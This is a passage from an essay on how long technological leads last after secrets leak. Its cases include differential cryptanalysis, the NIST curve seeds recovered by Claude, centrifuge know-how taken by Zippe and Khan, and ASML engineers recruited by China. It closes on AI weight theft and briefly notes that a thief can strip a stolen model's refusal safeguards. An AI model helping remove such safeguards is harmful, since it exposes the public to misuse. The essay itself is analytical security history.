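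DES then looks up the results in eight tables, which scramble the difference, but not perfectly evenly. In Coppersmith's example for one table, 32 pairs of inputs share the same difference. If the outputs were spread evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur twice, but one occurs eight times. An attacker can combine such likely steps across the cipher's 16 rounds to predict a final difference. When a pair of encrypted messages shows that difference, the attacker can start to work out parts of the key.

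The designers had chosen tables in which no output difference occurred more than eight times out of 32, and arranged the wiring between them so that an attacker would have to get through many tables. Breaking the full cipher therefore requires an attacker to choose more than 100 trillion messages and have them all encrypted with the secret key. Ciphers without these defences were much easier to break.

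Coppersmith named ten developers, including himself, and there were also several consultants and an unknown number of people at the NSA. They kept the secret until outsiders found it. Bert den Boer, a Dutch cryptographer, published some of the ideas in 1988. That year Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began to study the attack with Eli Biham, and they published *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* in 1990. Coppersmith then told them that IBM had known about the attack all along.

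Coppersmith's claim is easy to believe, even though he had an interest in defending his own design. The tables had been in print since the 1970s, so nobody could have adjusted them afterwards. Biham and Shamir also found, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker.

| Idea | Known in secret | Found openly | Years between | Holder confirmed it |
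|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | 1997 |
| The RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 3 to 4 | 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1988–90 | 14 to 16 | About 1992 |

Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret longer because outsiders were less likely to discover it. They studied DES more than any other cipher, and DES was built to resist this attack. Biham and Shamir developed their first version of the attack while working on FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. Because the attack was secret, FEAL's designers did not know to defend against it, and the resulting weakness helped Biham and Shamir discover it.

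The intervals end when open researchers caught up, but Soviet cryptographers may have caught up at a different time. The Soviet Union employed many excellent mathematicians who could not publish, so if they had found differential cryptanalysis in 1980, nobody outside would have heard about it. The table also leaves out any idea that is still secret. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known about, and he refused to answer.

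### The elliptic-curve seeds

Another American standard, published in 2000, revived suspicion of the NSA. It uses elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime. Many websites and programs depend on such curves to prove that they are genuine. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly every value of b is safe as far as anyone knows, but someone could in principle choose one that weakens the encryption.

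To rule this out, the standard calculated each b from a starting number, called a seed, using a scrambling process whose output nobody can control. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, so it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break. The worry was reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

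The best explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for them. In a message quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he remembered making them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact words. The colleague who wrote the program had forgotten too, and nobody could find the records. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the phrases (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

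There were no phrases. In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, its AI model, without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026).

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude guessed that the program had used one of the simple random number generators supplied with 1990s software, and tested the seeds for signs of one. In some related seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. This matched a generator that returns 31 bits at a time. Claude then ran the generator backwards and found that it had started from the time on the computer's clock.

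Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer with his own program. The seed of the best-known curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started at 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997, and its origin had stayed secret for 29 years.

The discovery also makes a backdoor very unlikely. One proposed way of rigging a curve needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 2³⁰ choices, about a trillionth of the number needed. Nobody knows why the program skipped about half of the seeds that would have worked, including one for P-256.

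Before this, the main reassurance was a 2015 argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who thought it implausible that the NSA had known of a weakness that escaped more than 15 years of open research. The argument was not conclusive, because differential cryptanalysis had escaped open research for about that long.

No spy could have stolen the origin of the seeds, because nobody who knew it was left. Claude recovered it from numbers that had been public for 25 years. But this kind of secret was unusually easy to recover, because a computer could check any guess immediately and a two-year period has only about 63 million seconds to try. People had failed partly because Solinas honestly misremembered the origin, which led them to look for a joke. Claude did not have that false lead. Cook points out that much of the work was brute force and that the result does not show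 that AI can break encryption.

Two findings from July 2026 are closer to differential cryptanalysis because they involved new methods of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using another version of Claude significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affects systems now in use. But if such a model had been available when the DES tables were first printed, it might have found differential cryptanalysis in much less than 14 years.

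## Engineers who carried know-how abroad: uranium centrifuges and chip-making machines

Much of the skill needed to build a difficult machine is tacit, so a rival may gain more by hiring an engineer than by stealing drawings. Engineers twice carried uranium centrifuge know-how across borders, from the Soviet Union to the West and then from the Netherlands to Pakistan. China is now using former employees of the Dutch company ASML to copy the machines that print the most advanced computer chips.

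### Zippe's memory

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which raises the share of the rare form that most reactors and some bombs need. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges under the physicist Jesse Beams but gave up on them. After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on centrifuges, including an Austrian named Gernot Zippe, and after years of tinkering they built machines that worked.

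The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take any notes or reports. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he was astonished at how far behind Western researchers were. "I had it in my head," he recalled in *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a New York Times article reprinted by Electricity Forum. He then rebuilt the Soviet machine from memory at the University of Virginia, where Beams worked, while American officials supervised him.

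He did this in 1958 and 1959, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog. The captives had taken at most about ten years to develop the machine, and Zippe rebuilt it in about two. So he may have saved his hosts up to eight years, though probably fewer, since Beams already had experience with centrifuges.

The US government asked Zippe to join its secret nuclear programme and become an American citizen. He refused because the offer reminded him too much of his years in the Soviet Union, and he went on promoting centrifuges in Europe. A centrifuge industry still took over a decade to develop there. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco, a joint uranium enrichment company, in 1971.

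The work in Virginia was apparently unclassified, which is surprising because American officials were already worried about centrifuges spreading. Burr (2015) traces their diplomacy on the subject back to 1954. In the 1960s the United States insisted that the Netherlands and other countries classify the technology, partly because a foreigner might get hold of the designs, according to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a collection of archive documents, but a foreigner still obtained them.

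### Khan at Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Belgium, moved to a suburb of Amsterdam in May 1972 to work for FDO, an engineering consultancy. FDO's parent company was an important contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, according to an extract on the Simon & Schuster website from David Albright's book. Five months before Khan's move, Pakistan had lost a war with India and the territory that became Bangladesh.

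The Dutch authorities checked Khan's background by having him fill in a questionnaire. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he wrote that he planned to become a Dutch citizen and that his wife was Dutch, though she was South African. Urenco's founding treaty required all three countries to agree before he saw anything secret. But two years later he was working at the centrifuge plant in Almelo, translating classified German documents.

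Security at the plant was relaxed. The centrifuge building had a snack shop, and people without full clearance regularly walked through it. Khan's colleagues often saw him there with a notebook and did not find this suspicious, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*.

Khan took centrifuge designs and a list of the plant's suppliers and subcontractors. A secret Dutch government report concluded in 1979 that he had been able to copy what was then very advanced centrifuge technology, according to the website Kernenergie in Nederland. A Dutch official told Time that Khan had compiled the list from the documents he was translating.

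By August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands, Pakistan had begun to buy parts from those suppliers. A physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for electrical equipment to control the centrifuges' motors. In October, FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work after reports that he had asked suspicious questions at a trade show in Switzerland. He returned to Pakistan that December.

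| Date | Event | Time since Khan's return |
|---|---|---|
| December 1975 | Khan returns to Pakistan | – |
| April 1978 | First enrichment | 2 years 4 months |
| Early 1983 | Uranium enriched enough for a bomb | About 7 years |
| December 1984 | Khan reports that a weapon is ready | 9 years |
| May 1998 | First nuclear tests | 22 years 5 months |

*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) describes the television interview in which Khan gave the three middle dates. Khan liked to take credit, and Pakistan's atomic energy commission, which competed with his laboratory, was also working on a bomb. The last date is a poor guide to engineering progress, because Pakistan tested in May 1998 in response to India's tests about two weeks before and could probably have tested more than a decade earlier.

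### What Khan could not take

Pakistani industry could not make many of the precise parts in the centrifuge designs, and a laboratory founded in 1976 could not quickly learn to make them. The list of Urenco's suppliers solved much of this problem. Officials used it as a shopping list, and dummy companies and agents in Europe bought the items one at a time, according to Time. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that purchases accelerated after 1975 and that many parts came from Dutch firms Khan knew.

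Khan also had strong support at home. In *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, he recalled with gratitude that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave the project a board of three senior officials, one of whom looked after it for 17 years.

Even so, Pakistan took about twice as long to go from first enriching uranium to producing bomb material as it had taken to go from Khan's departure from Amsterdam to that first enrichment. Building many centrifuges and keeping them all running took longer than getting a few to work. Pakistan also needed a bomb design, which Khan could not have stolen from Urenco because the company made fuel for power stations. China reportedly supplied one in the early 1980s.

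In 2004 Khan confessed to having sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. Libya got designs and a large number of parts, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched any uranium. This suggests that designs and parts are much less useful to a country without anyone who has worked with them. Libya also had less urgency than Pakistan and a weaker group of engineers, so Khan's presence in Pakistan doesn't explain all of the difference between the two programmes.

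According to the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching Khan and twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

### The chip-printing machine

Fifty years later, another Dutch secret is leaving the country in a similar way. Lithography machines print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, which allow more powerful chips. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest machines, which only ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength about a fourteenth as long.

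Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. To generate the light, the machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at about 200,000 °C. The German firm Zeiss produces the mirrors, and each takes months to make. The machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million.

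ASML had a prototype in 2001, but chips made with its machines went on sale only in 2019. In between, it spent billions of euros making the machines powerful and reliable enough for a factory. Getting from a prototype to a factory machine is partly a problem of organisation. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, on China's effort to build even the older DUV machines. He said that a prototype alone achieves nothing and that thousands of vendors and customers have to move together.

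Export controls stop China from buying finished EUV machines. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block the sales in 2018, and ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer. Later controls also cover the more advanced DUV machines. ASML still sells China some DUV machines, based on a 2015 design that it has since improved eight times. Chinese chipmakers can use them to print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this raises costs and spoils more chips, which is one reason China is short of AI computing power.

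The controls do much less to stop people. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, finished in early 2025, filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

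Starting in 2019, China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were the best targets because they knew a great deal and had fewer obligations to an employer. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the facility, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names.

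About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from ASML machines, and received a bonus when they succeeded. A camera over each desk recorded them. This may have been the operation's cleverest step, because the recordings preserved some of the skill that is usually lost when an engineer leaves. Other machine parts came from second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the real buyer. Chinese sites were still auctioning older ASML equipment in October 2025.

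The Reuters account relies mainly on two unnamed people, with others confirming some details. The two said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. People inside a project may overstate its progress, but these two also described its failures. The team had failed to make the machine as compact as ASML's, had made it many times larger to get more power, and still lacked optics as good as those from Zeiss.

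ASML has few ways to stop former employees from taking their know-how abroad. European privacy laws limit how closely it can track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China specialist who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government is working on rules that would make research institutes screen staff who handle sensitive technology, but these would not apply to a retired engineer already in Shenzhen.

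### Where it stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly reported that the Shenzhen machine has made a chip. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in the autumn that China was developing EUV machines but said its industry still depended on DUV. He gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Reuters had reported that Huawei coordinates much of the effort, so his silence on dates may reflect secrecy as much as doubt.

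In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML reached about 250 watts in 2017. The South Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspected that such announcements serve to attract funding and press Washington to relax its controls. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

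In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that China had begun producing advanced DUV machines, with deliveries to large chipmakers due that year (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Planned output is about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

The optics are a more serious problem. The Financial Times found that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses presumably came from ASML machines or through a middleman. If China still needs German optics for the older technology, it is unlikely to have solved the much harder problem of EUV mirrors.

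Some American officials suspected that China had obtained a complete EUV machine. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, raised this with ASML's executives, and that the company denied it in June. ASML also denied delivering any EUV-specific parts to China. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, it gave the Americans a list of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China. The list is good evidence that no whole machine is missing, but it can't show what happened to every part that customers replaced.

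ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China was 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips. The headline of Ifeng's *How far is China from an EUV machine?* (2026) changed this to a different claim, that China needs 10 to 15 more years to catch up. ASML's customers first made EUV chips commercially in 2019, so China would be 11 years behind if it made its first in 2030, the target given by Reuters' sources. That is consistent with Fouquet's estimate, but the comparison understates China's lag, because making a working chip on a prototype machine is far short of selling chips commercially.

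A Zeiss manager also put the gap at about 15 years, according to *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). Both companies have something to gain from such estimates. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would further restrict DUV sales. Fouquet argues that selling China old machines keeps it behind, while cutting it off would make it work harder on its own. He may be right, but ASML benefits from those sales, and the Reuters report suggests that China was already working about as hard as it could.

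### What the engineers saved, and what they could not

Experienced people got a first machine running quickly. Zippe took about two years, Khan's laboratory a little over two, and the Shenzhen team at most six, counting from the start of the recruitment drive. Then progress slowed. Pakistan needed almost five more years to make bomb material, and the Chinese prototype is not known to have produced a chip in nearly two years of running.

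Pakistan got through the slow stage partly because it could buy the parts it couldn't make. Many European firms produced them, often for other purposes, and governments were slow to notice the orders. By contrast, only Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, and everyone is watching for a Chinese order. Former ASML staff can explain what a good mirror has to do, but the skills to make one stayed at Zeiss. To repeat Khan's success, a Chinese buyer would need to recruit engineers from dozens of suppliers as well as from ASML.

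Pakistan and China also needed different things from their machines. Pakistan could tolerate centrifuges that broke down often, because it wanted only a small amount of uranium and would pay almost any price for it. A chip factory has to print billions of tiny features correctly, day after day. China's government might accept expensive chips from an unreliable machine if the chips were for weapons or AI, which would let China have a useful machine sooner. Chipmakers that also serve the phone market would still prefer ASML's machines.

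It is too early to measure how much time the ASML veterans have saved. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to match the West, while people in the project were hoping for working chips about five years after the end of 2025. These forecasts have different goals, so the five-year gap between them is weak evidence of what recruitment achieved. Outsiders may simply have underestimated China's own engineers, as with the American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works as an analyst, gave Reuters another reason, unrelated to recruitment, why China might be faster than ASML was. China knows that EUV pays, while ASML spent two decades without knowing whether it ever would.

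## How long the advantages lasted, and what decided it

China's attempt to copy the chip-printing machine is still undecided, but most of the other contests have a result. The table compares the contests, with durations in years unless stated otherwise. Figures marked "Est." are estimates or depend on a disputed definition, and the rest come from dated events.

| Case and rival | First working | Time to disclosure | Lead | Time saved | Main route of loss | What held the rival back afterwards |
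|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | 1945 | Est. 1–9 months before the first test | 4.1 | Est. 1–3 | Insiders | Uranium and plutonium |
| Hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | 1952 | Est. 3, from the idea | 3.1 | Est. 0 | Independent discovery | 20 months of building |
| B-29 bomber, Soviet Union | 1944 | Under 2 months from first combat | 5 | Est. 1–4 | Emergency landing | Materials and electronics |
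| Nene jet engine, Soviet Union | 1951, in a British fighter | Sold 4–5 years earlier | None (Soviet fighter came 2 years sooner) | No estimate | Legal sale | Turbine-blade alloy |
| Sidewinder missile, Soviet Union | 1956 | About 2 | Est. 4–5 | No estimate | Unexploded missile | Heat seeker |
| IBM mainframes, Soviet Union | 1960s | Unknown | Est. 7–8 | No estimate | Reverse engineering | Mass production of electronics |
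| Submarine quieting, Soviet Union | 1961 | Est. 5 or more | Est. 9–18 | Est. 0–6 | Insider, then illegal sale | Shipyard quality control |
| Stealth aircraft, Soviet Union then Russia | 1983 | Theory in print from 1962 | Est. 37 | No estimate | Open publication | Manufacturing, money, priorities |
| Stealth fighter, China | 2005 | Est. up to 6, for some parts | 12 (est. 21 with the intended engine) | No estimate | Hacking | Engines |
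| Reading Enigma, Germany | 1940 | Not before the war ended | 5, to the end of the war | None | None known | Trust in its own machine |
| Venona, Soviet Union | 1946 | Est. up to 2 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Insider | Telegrams already in American files |
| Public-key encryption, open researchers | 1973 | 3–4 | None clear | 0 | Independent discovery | Nothing |
| Differential cryptanalysis, open researchers | 1974 or earlier | 14–16 | 14–16 | 0 | Independent discovery | Nothing |
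| Soviet centrifuge, United States | Est. by 1956 | Est. 1–2 | Est. 3 or more | Est. up to 8 | Returning engineer | Little |
| Urenco centrifuge, Pakistan | Est. early 1970s | Est. up to 4 | Est. 7 | No estimate | Engineer | Running many machines at once |
| EUV chip-printing machine, China | 2019 | Est. under 6 | 7 so far | Too early to say | Former employees | Mirrors and other suppliers' parts |

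The elliptic-curve seeds are missing because not knowing where they came from held no rival back.

The figures for the leads are the most reliable because they mostly depend on when a weapon was tested or entered service. The figures for time saved are the least reliable, and half the rows have no usable one.

For the machines, the lead usually outlasted the secret, often by years. How long a secret was kept is a poor guide to how long the lead lasted. The design of the atomic bomb leaked before the bomb existed, yet the United States still had a four-year lead. The key idea of the hydrogen bomb apparently never leaked, and that lead lasted three years.

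### Whether the rival could build it

The simplest explanation for a long lead, and the one that fits the most cases in the table, is that the rival knew what to do but could not do it. The Soviet Union had to make plutonium, aluminium sheet and turbine alloys before it could use the information it had been given, and China has not yet been able to make the mirrors it needs. Westwick points out that the idea of a machine gun was familiar long before anyone could manufacture the guns and ammunition.

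The best evidence on this from outside the cases is the study of nuclear weapons design by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which also appears in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer models only approximated a real explosion, so they relied on judgement learned from senior colleagues and from seeing how their own designs performed in tests. Production also needed judgement, because parts often arrived with small nicks and scratches and designers at the Livermore laboratory had to decide which ones mattered. They handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system.

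Britain is the most telling case in the study because it had nearly every advantage in copying the American plutonium bomb, yet the copy took five years, longer than the original. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they wrote a manual for the bomb from memory. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had given him an excellent memory for the details. A 1944 plan put the staff needed for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors, at fewer than 400. By early 1952 there were over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working on the bomb alone. The team couldn't stop the explosive lenses from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

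Pakistan had a similar experience. American officials said China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test, yet Pakistani engineers needed several years to master implosion. One official remarked that having a design doesn't mean a country can build the bomb on its first try.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press for making explosive lenses and high-speed cameras for studying implosion, but by 1991 it had at least five designs and no bomb. Its best design used so much uranium, packed so close to the point of a chain reaction, that an inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the failure to a shortage of skilled people. Israel also set the program back by bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, which left Iraq with only the harder route of enriching uranium.

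The study has two weaknesses, and its authors acknowledge both. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say their skills would decay without tests, but the few who favoured a ban agreed that such skills mattered. The more serious weakness is that almost every country had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while designing the bomb, so the dates cannot show how long the design took. Britain's troubles with casting and assembly are therefore better evidence than the Soviet dates.

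East Germany's spy records cover thousands of thefts, most of them obscure, which allows a different kind of test. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database of the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security service. It lists 189,725 items that informants in the West sent home between 1968 and 1989, each with keywords. They used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries, then checked whether industries that received more material closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. Productivity means how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method.

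Industries that received more stolen material closed more of the gap. By the published estimate, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The figures in the 2017 version imply only about 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. The direction of the effect is better supported, because the same stolen material had no clear effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries, as one would expect if the spying itself was responsible.

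Stolen material helped East Germany most where it was already nearly level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each item had about six times the effect it had in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, there was no clear effect. The table would suggest this pattern if the ability to build things determines how much a state gains from theft.

Spying did not stop East German electronics from falling further behind. The sector received about two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to an industry, yet West German electronics went from 4.8 times as productive in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the figure would have been 6.6 without the spying.

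Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. Patent counts may overstate the decline in research, since a copied invention is hard to patent, but the finding fits the Soviet experience with IBM's computers. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

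Manufacturing ability explains much less when a rival lacks an idea or a motive. Once Soviet physicists had the idea for the hydrogen bomb, they built one as fast as the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the hydrogen bomb as a partial exception to their argument, because three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had. Soviet shipyards could probably have made submarines quieter sooner if the navy had known how easily the Americans were following them. Anyone who understood public-key encryption could use it, so manufacturing ability cannot explain why it stayed secret for three or four years while differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least 14.

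### Whether using it gave it away

Rivals can observe a weapon once it is used, and sometimes capture it. The Soviet Union obtained its B-29s and its Sidewinder because their owners had used them in combat. Soviet designers learned from the American hydrogen bomb tests that a better method existed. By contrast, the British could read Enigma for years without the Germans noticing, as long as they disguised how they used the results.

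Whether a technology was used does not always explain how long its secret lasted. GCHQ is not known to have used public-key encryption, but outsiders still discovered it within a few years. DES was used daily around the world and its full design was published, but the attack it was built to resist stayed secret for at least 14 years. Russia examined the wreck of an F-117 but still took two decades to field its own stealth aircraft. Moscow already had the design of the atomic bomb before the United States used it, so the bomb's use did not give the design away.

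Using a technology often reveals to rivals that it works, and may also give them a specimen. How much this helps them depends on the technology. A Sidewinder missile could be copied in two or three years, but a piece of a stealth aircraft's skin is not enough to work out how to make it.

### Whether rivals were already close

Some discoveries come within reach of many people at once. After news of nuclear fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that it might allow a chain reaction, according to Ord. Only two people are known to have thought of such a reaction in the previous six years. Between May 1940 and early 1941, physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain separately worked out that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Secrecy in one of these countries would not have kept that idea from the others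 for long.

Public-key encryption fits this pattern, and so does the hydrogen bomb, if Soviet physicists found the idea themselves. Both secrets lasted about three years.

But being close to an idea doesn't guarantee a working system. Germany had the idea of a plutonium bomb about two months after the United States, and never built one. Its scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite, perhaps because their samples were impure, and so ruled out the material the Americans used in their reactors. The Soviet Union was even closer to stealth, because a Soviet physicist had published the theory. Differential cryptanalysis is a different kind of case, because many capable people were studying DES and still missed the technique.

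This explanation can also easily become circular, if the only evidence that rivals were close is that they soon succeeded. It is stronger evidence if several people made the same discovery within months, but historians usually learn of this only afterwards.

### How many people knew

The table gives little support to security officers' worry about how many people know a secret. The thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept their secret from Germany, while Moscow soon learned Venona's secret despite the project's tiny staff. Apparently only a small group knew about differential cryptanalysis, and that secret did last, but it might have lasted as long with a larger group if none of them had wanted to talk.

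Enigma is the clearest comparison because Germany and the Soviet Union were both trying to learn about the same work by the same people. Germany learned nothing in five years, while the Soviet Union knew within two and a half because at least one man at Bletchley Park wanted to help it. The sympathies of the staff explain that difference, since the number of people who knew the secret was the same in both cases.

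The size of the workforce may still matter within a single organisation. Adding a thousand people to Los Alamos would presumably have added some risk of a leak, and an effect like that could easily go undetected in 16 cases that differ in almost everything else. If Gilli and Gilli are right about how many people share the skill behind a modern weapon, a large workforce may even protect a state's lead while making its secrets more likely to leak.

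### Bostrom's races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to judge how far one AI project might get ahead of the next. He looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers competed over and concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical. His table also gives dates for other countries, including China, and these show longer gaps.

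| Technology | First country | Gap to the other superpower | Gap to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months | 19 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months | 15 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months | 13 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month | 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months | 12 years |
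| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months | 37 years |

The superpower gaps are short partly because both sides were already working hard on the same technologies. When one country launched a satellite, the other had a rocket nearly ready. Most of the longer leads in the first table come from fields where the rival started late, had other priorities or lacked the industry. Bostrom's range is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a lead lasts between two well-matched rivals in an open race, but a bad guide to how long a leader can stay ahead of everyone else. Two of his six technologies also appear in the first table, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

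Bostrom also argues that gaps have narrowed over the centuries. China kept silk production secret for more than two thousand years, with death as the penalty for revealing it, and Europeans took about a thousand years to master porcelain. The trend is hard to dispute over such a long span, but it is less obvious over the past eighty years, because stealth, one of the newer technologies, has the longest leads in the first table.

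### The trouble with famous cases

An obvious objection is that nobody drew these cases at random. They are famous ones, and the secrets that states still guard are missing.

Because of this, the table cannot show how long secrets typically last before disclosure, what share of them leak, or whether insiders are the most common route for leaks. The comparison of headcounts is also less reliable, because historians are least likely to hear about small groups that kept their secrets.

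Other conclusions need only a few sound examples. The atomic bomb alone shows that a lead can last for years after a rival obtains the design, however many secrets are missing from the table. Britain had difficulty copying a bomb that its own scientists had helped to build, and this is still good evidence even though the bomb is a famous case. The Stasi records also help because they include dull and useless thefts as well as good ones, although they come from one country and mostly concern civilian industry.

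The Soviet Union's prominence in the table is a less obvious bias that may matter more. It is the rival in nine of the 16 rows, counting the one it shares with Russia. Soviet factories had trouble making advanced products reliably and in quantity, so the finding that manufacturing decides the lead could partly reflect the Soviet economy. The British and Pakistani bombs and China's jet engines suggest that the problem is more general. Still, the table has few rivals that were already among the world's best manufacturers when they obtained the secret, and such rivals would probably catch up sooner.

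## AI model weights: a finished product in one file

In most of the earlier cases, a rival that obtained a secret still needed years to build a working copy. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip most of that work. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the finished model with suitable chips and software.

### Copying the product itself

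A stolen AI model can answer questions and write code as soon as the thief gets it running. Stolen aircraft files, such as the F-35 test plan that Su Bin sent on, only give information about an aircraft that somebody still has to build. Every number in a copied model file also matches the original, whereas Tupolev's engineers had to use aluminium sheet of the wrong thickness for their copy.

Tacit knowledge protects weights less than it protects a jet engine. The people who trained the model needed a lot of skill, but the results of that skill are already in the file. A thief can also train the stolen weights further on their own data, or remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

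The file is large but not unmanageable. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. The model is about 15 times as large as the 65 gigabytes that Su's group claimed to have taken, which would have crossed the same connection in under an hour and a half.

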